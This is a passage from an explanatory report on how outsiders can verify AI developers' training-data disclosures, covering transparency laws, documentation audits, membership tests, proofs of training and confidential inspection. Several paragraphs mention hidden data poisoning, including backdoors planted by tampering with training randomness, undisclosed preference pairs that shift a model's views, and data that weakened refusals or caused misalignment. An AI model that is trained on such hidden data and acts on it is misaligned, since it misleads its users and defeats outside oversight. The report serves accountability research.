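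### Three gaps between disclosure and knowledge

Shen and colleagues identify three gaps between what data transparency laws are meant to achieve and what they actually achieve. They mainly discuss privacy, copyright and data quality, but the gaps also affect anyone trying to learn about a model's values.

The specification gap is the difference between a law's goal and the disclosures it requires. To judge whether a dataset represents a population, an auditor needs either a large random sample or the whole dataset, and AB 2013 and the EU summary provide neither. Judging a model's values takes even more information, because a developer can give some examples extra weight in training, and even a complete copy of the training text would not reveal those choices. Shen and colleagues note that no transparency requirement covers them when they are part of the training algorithm.

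AB 2013 is hard to enforce because it sets no penalties of its own and names no enforcement agency. California would probably have to use its general law against unfair competition, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs would have to show that they lost money because a developer failed to disclose something. Someone who received slanted political answers could rarely show that.

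As of January 2026, the attorney general had neither issued guidance nor begun enforcement, according to Sokhansanj. Popular AI reports that the state's justice department has asked for money to monitor and enforce the law. A detailed summary exposes a developer to copyright and privacy lawsuits, which may cost far more than the penalty for a vague summary.

Food labels, which inspired many proposals for AI disclosure, show how weak enforcement can be even when inspectors can test the product. In random samples from 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Yet it obtained only two court injunctions for misleading labels between 1998 and 2008. Claims about a model's training data are harder to check, because no test comparable to a laboratory vitamin test can measure how much of the data came from state media.

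The impact gap is the difference between publishing information and changing what people do. Few users will read a long description of training data, and those who do may have no better model to choose. For example, someone who objects to a left-leaning corpus would find no alternative among the three English-language pretraining corpora that Ceron and colleagues examined, because all three lean left.

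Developers can also comply while telling readers almost nothing, for example by listing thousands of sources without saying which matter most. Shen and colleagues therefore want disclosures designed for journalists, academics and nonprofits, who could interpret them for the public. A user choosing an assistant would probably find a well-run comparison of models' answers more useful than any data summary.

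### What open developers document

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, Stanford researchers' rating of AI developers, found that transparency improved in 2024. Its December 2025 edition found that transparency was declining again and that major gaps remained in what developers disclosed about data and computing resources.

In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) applied 24 of the index's criteria to 41 releases from 17 model families. All were downloadable models, so the results don't cover closed ones such as GPT or Claude. The criteria concern pretraining, including where the data came from, how the developer processed it and how much computing power training used. GPT-5.6 drafted the scores, and both researchers checked them against the documents.

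The average release met 8.9 of the 24 criteria. The 27 releases that offered weights but little of their training data or code averaged 5.2, while the 14 that were more fully open averaged 16.1. Part of this difference results from the scoring method, because publishing data and code counted toward both a release's classification and its score.

The criteria that releases met most often reveal little about values:

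| What the release documented | Releases meeting the criterion, out of 41 |
|---|---|
| Stages of training | 41 |
| Amount of data | 37 |
| Composition by domain | 3 |
| Composition by language | 2 |

The composition of a model's training data would be more useful to know than its size, because a total of trillions of tokens doesn't show whose views the text expresses. A breakdown by language, for example, could identify languages with so little text that a government's publications might make up a large share of it.

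Documentation got worse more often than it improved from one release to the next. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of successive releases within the same family. The score fell in 11, rose in 6 and stayed the same in 7. In total, newer releases lost credit for 38 criteria that their predecessors had met and gained credit for 28. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 for its early models to 3 for V4-Flash.

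A total score can also hide the loss of information an investigator needs. Meta named the sources for the first Llama model and gave the proportion it sampled from each. For Llama 3.1, it explained its data processing well but gave only broad categories of sources. Llama 3.1 scored higher than Llama 2, but someone looking for the source of a political slant would have learned more from the first model's list of sources.

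These losses don't mean that developers withdrew documents or hid anything. A developer may have kept using the same data without saying so, in which case the new release got no credit for the old description. A release can also fail a strict criterion and still provide useful information. The audit's biggest limitation for studying values is that it excluded post-training data.

### Why a finished model cannot confirm that a disclosure is complete

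An outsider could test a developer's claim to have disclosed all its training data by trying to get the model to reproduce text that is missing from the disclosure. Any such text would be evidence of an omission, but failing to find any would prove little, because models learn from far more text than they can recite. Even deliberate attempts to extract training data recover only part of it. For example, a few thousand preference pairs could change how a model talks about a government without the model ever repeating one of them.

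A membership test is more sensitive. The tester measures the probability the model assigns to a particular text and compares it with the probabilities of similar texts that were not in the training data. If the text's probability is unusually high, the model may have been trained on it.

Tests of whether a text was in the training data are unreliable for single documents. Suppose 1% of 10,000 candidate documents were in the training data, and a test flags 60% of those and 5% of the rest. It would correctly flag 60 documents and wrongly flag 495, so only about 11% of the flagged documents would have been in the training data.

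The same test could work well on a large collection. If it flagged 600 of 1,000 articles from a state newspaper, when only about 50 would be expected by chance, the developer almost certainly used some of that newspaper's text. The comparison texts would have to be similar to the articles in style and date, or the test might only be detecting how predictable official prose is. A positive result also would not prove that the developer collected the articles from the newspaper, because the developer may have obtained copies from ordinary websites.

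It is also hard to define what counts as being in the training data. If a developer translated or paraphrased the newspaper's articles, a search for exact phrases could find nothing even though the model had learned their content. Conversely, Shen and colleagues cite research showing that models can reproduce a passage word for word without having trained on it, by combining fragments from elsewhere.

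Publishers can make their text easier to detect in training data by adding canaries, which are strings that are very unlikely to appear anywhere else. If a model later completes the string, it was almost certainly trained on that text. But this works only if the publisher added the canary before the developer collected the text and the developer's filters didn't remove it. It would not expose a dataset that the developer wrote itself, such as answers praising the developer's owner.

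None of these methods can rule out an undisclosed dataset that nobody thought to test for. In a copyright case against Meta, the company identified nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, as training data for its AI. Even with access to the court's disclosure process, the opposing lawyers had to argue that this list was implausibly short. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that the judge found it "rather fanciful" that Meta had used only those nine.

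### What a proof of training could establish

Cryptography might eventually provide a much stronger check. Before training, the developer would publish a hash of the dataset, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the data. After training, it would publish a mathematical proof that every training step used only data matching that hash. Outsiders could check the proof without seeing the data.

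A proof covering every stage of training would establish that the developer trained the model on nothing else, which examining the finished model cannot establish. If the proof covered only post-training, the developer could still have hidden something in the pretraining data. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, since a developer can plant some backdoors by tampering with those alone.

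But proving which dataset a developer used doesn't show what is in it. The number lists from the owl experiment would pass such a check, as would a corpus full of state-scripted news. Someone would still have to inspect the data or test the model.

Shen and colleagues treat these proofs as a subject for further research and call for faster methods. Developers could also train models inside secure hardware that certifies which program is running. Both approaches depend on exact copies of the data. Changing one comma produces a different hash, so an investigator can't use a hash to check whether a dataset contains a paraphrase of a particular article.

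### How this compares with checking behavior

Claims about a model's behavior are much easier for outsiders to check, because they can repeat the questions. Naseh and colleagues could check a security firm's claim about DeepSeek's censorship by asking an OpenAI model what appear to be the same questions. Nobody outside OpenAI or Google could similarly test the companies' data summaries.

Most commercial developers let outsiders see a model's answers but not its weights or activations, so outsiders can repeat a questionnaire but not an audit of the model's internals. The version they test may also differ from the one most people use. OpenAI raised this objection when a test found that GPT-6.1 Sol favored Democrats.

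Companies can also change or retire a model after an audit, so Waight and colleagues had to repeat theirs on newer models. Versions of the same model can behave differently, as Perplexity's compressed and full-precision versions did. A useful audit report therefore includes the model version, date, interface, system prompt and original answers. If the weights are downloadable, other researchers can test the same model years later.

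The training data for a given version of a model doesn't change after training, so an accurate disclosure stays accurate. But outsiders mostly have to trust that the disclosure is accurate, whereas they can check a claim about the model's behavior for as long as the model is available.

### Confidential inspection

A developer could let outsiders analyze its data without giving them a copy. Two nonprofits, OpenMined and EleutherAI, tried this in a demonstration described in OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data*. EleutherAI acted as the developer and kept a training dataset of more than 200,000 documents on its own computers.

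The outside evaluator first received mock data with the same structure as the real dataset but none of its private contents. The evaluator used it to write and test a program that searches for documents about three biological agents. EleutherAI reviewed the program, ran it on the real data, and inspected the results before releasing a summary, so the evaluator never saw the documents themselves.

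The search flagged about 60 documents. Because the organizers knew which documents it should have found, they could measure its accuracy:

| Search term | Flagged documents that were correct | Correct documents that the search found |
|---|---|---|
| "subtilis" (a soil bacterium) | 79% | 79% |
| "RSV" (a respiratory virus) | 11% | 60% |
| "influenza" | 21% | 57% |

The searches were simple because they were meant to test the procedure. A political slant would be harder to find than the name of a virus, since slanted text may not contain any distinctive word. But some of the methods covered earlier would suit this arrangement. An evaluator could supply a collection of state-scripted articles and have the developer run a program that counts matching passages. The result might be a single percentage, which would reveal little about the rest of the data.

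The developer has a lot of control in this arrangement. It learns what the evaluator is looking for, and it can reject a program or decide which results to release. OpenMined acknowledges that the evaluator cannot yet be sure the program ran as agreed on the promised data. A dishonest developer could run it on a cleaned copy of the data. If a proof of training became practical, the evaluator could check that the inspected dataset had the same hash as the one used to train the model.

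OpenMined suggests extending the method to a model's weights, activations and gradients. This would be especially useful for studying values, because the best methods for predicting what a model will learn from a dataset require access to both. An evaluator could then look for the training examples that most influenced a model's views on a government, while the developer kept the model and data private.

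Shen and colleagues mention a case in which a US court let data owners inspect OpenAI's training data for unauthorized use of their work. They warn that a nonexpert might search only for exact phrases and miss paraphrases or translations. Someone looking for propaganda could easily make the same mistake.

### What full disclosure makes possible

Outsiders can search the training data of a fully open model such as Olmo 3 without the developer's permission, and interpret a summary of it without the developer's help. They can also use the data to answer questions the developer never considered, as Ceron and colleagues did when they estimated the data's political balance.

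Olmo 3 met 17 of the 24 criteria in Islam and Zaman's audit. It was one of the three releases with adequate documentation of domains, but it did not meet the criterion for languages. Anyone who needs the language breakdown can calculate it from the public data, which outsiders could not do for a closed model.

Full disclosure also lets outsiders test whether the developer used the published data. Ai2 released the training code and intermediate versions of Olmo 3, so a skeptic could start from one saved version, repeat the next part of training and compare the result with the next saved version. Small differences could come from the hardware, but a large one might indicate undisclosed data or settings. Repeating all of pretraining would be very expensive, but checking a few randomly chosen parts would cost much less.

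Researchers who have the training data can also change it and retrain the model. Paulo and colleagues did this and showed that some examples of bad advice caused more misalignment than others. A summary doesn't include the data needed for such an experiment, though it might give researchers the idea for one.

Even with full disclosure, someone has to look for the problem. Olmo 3's public data included the preference pairs that weakened models' refusals, but these were identified only when Bhalla and colleagues applied a method designed to find unexpected effects.
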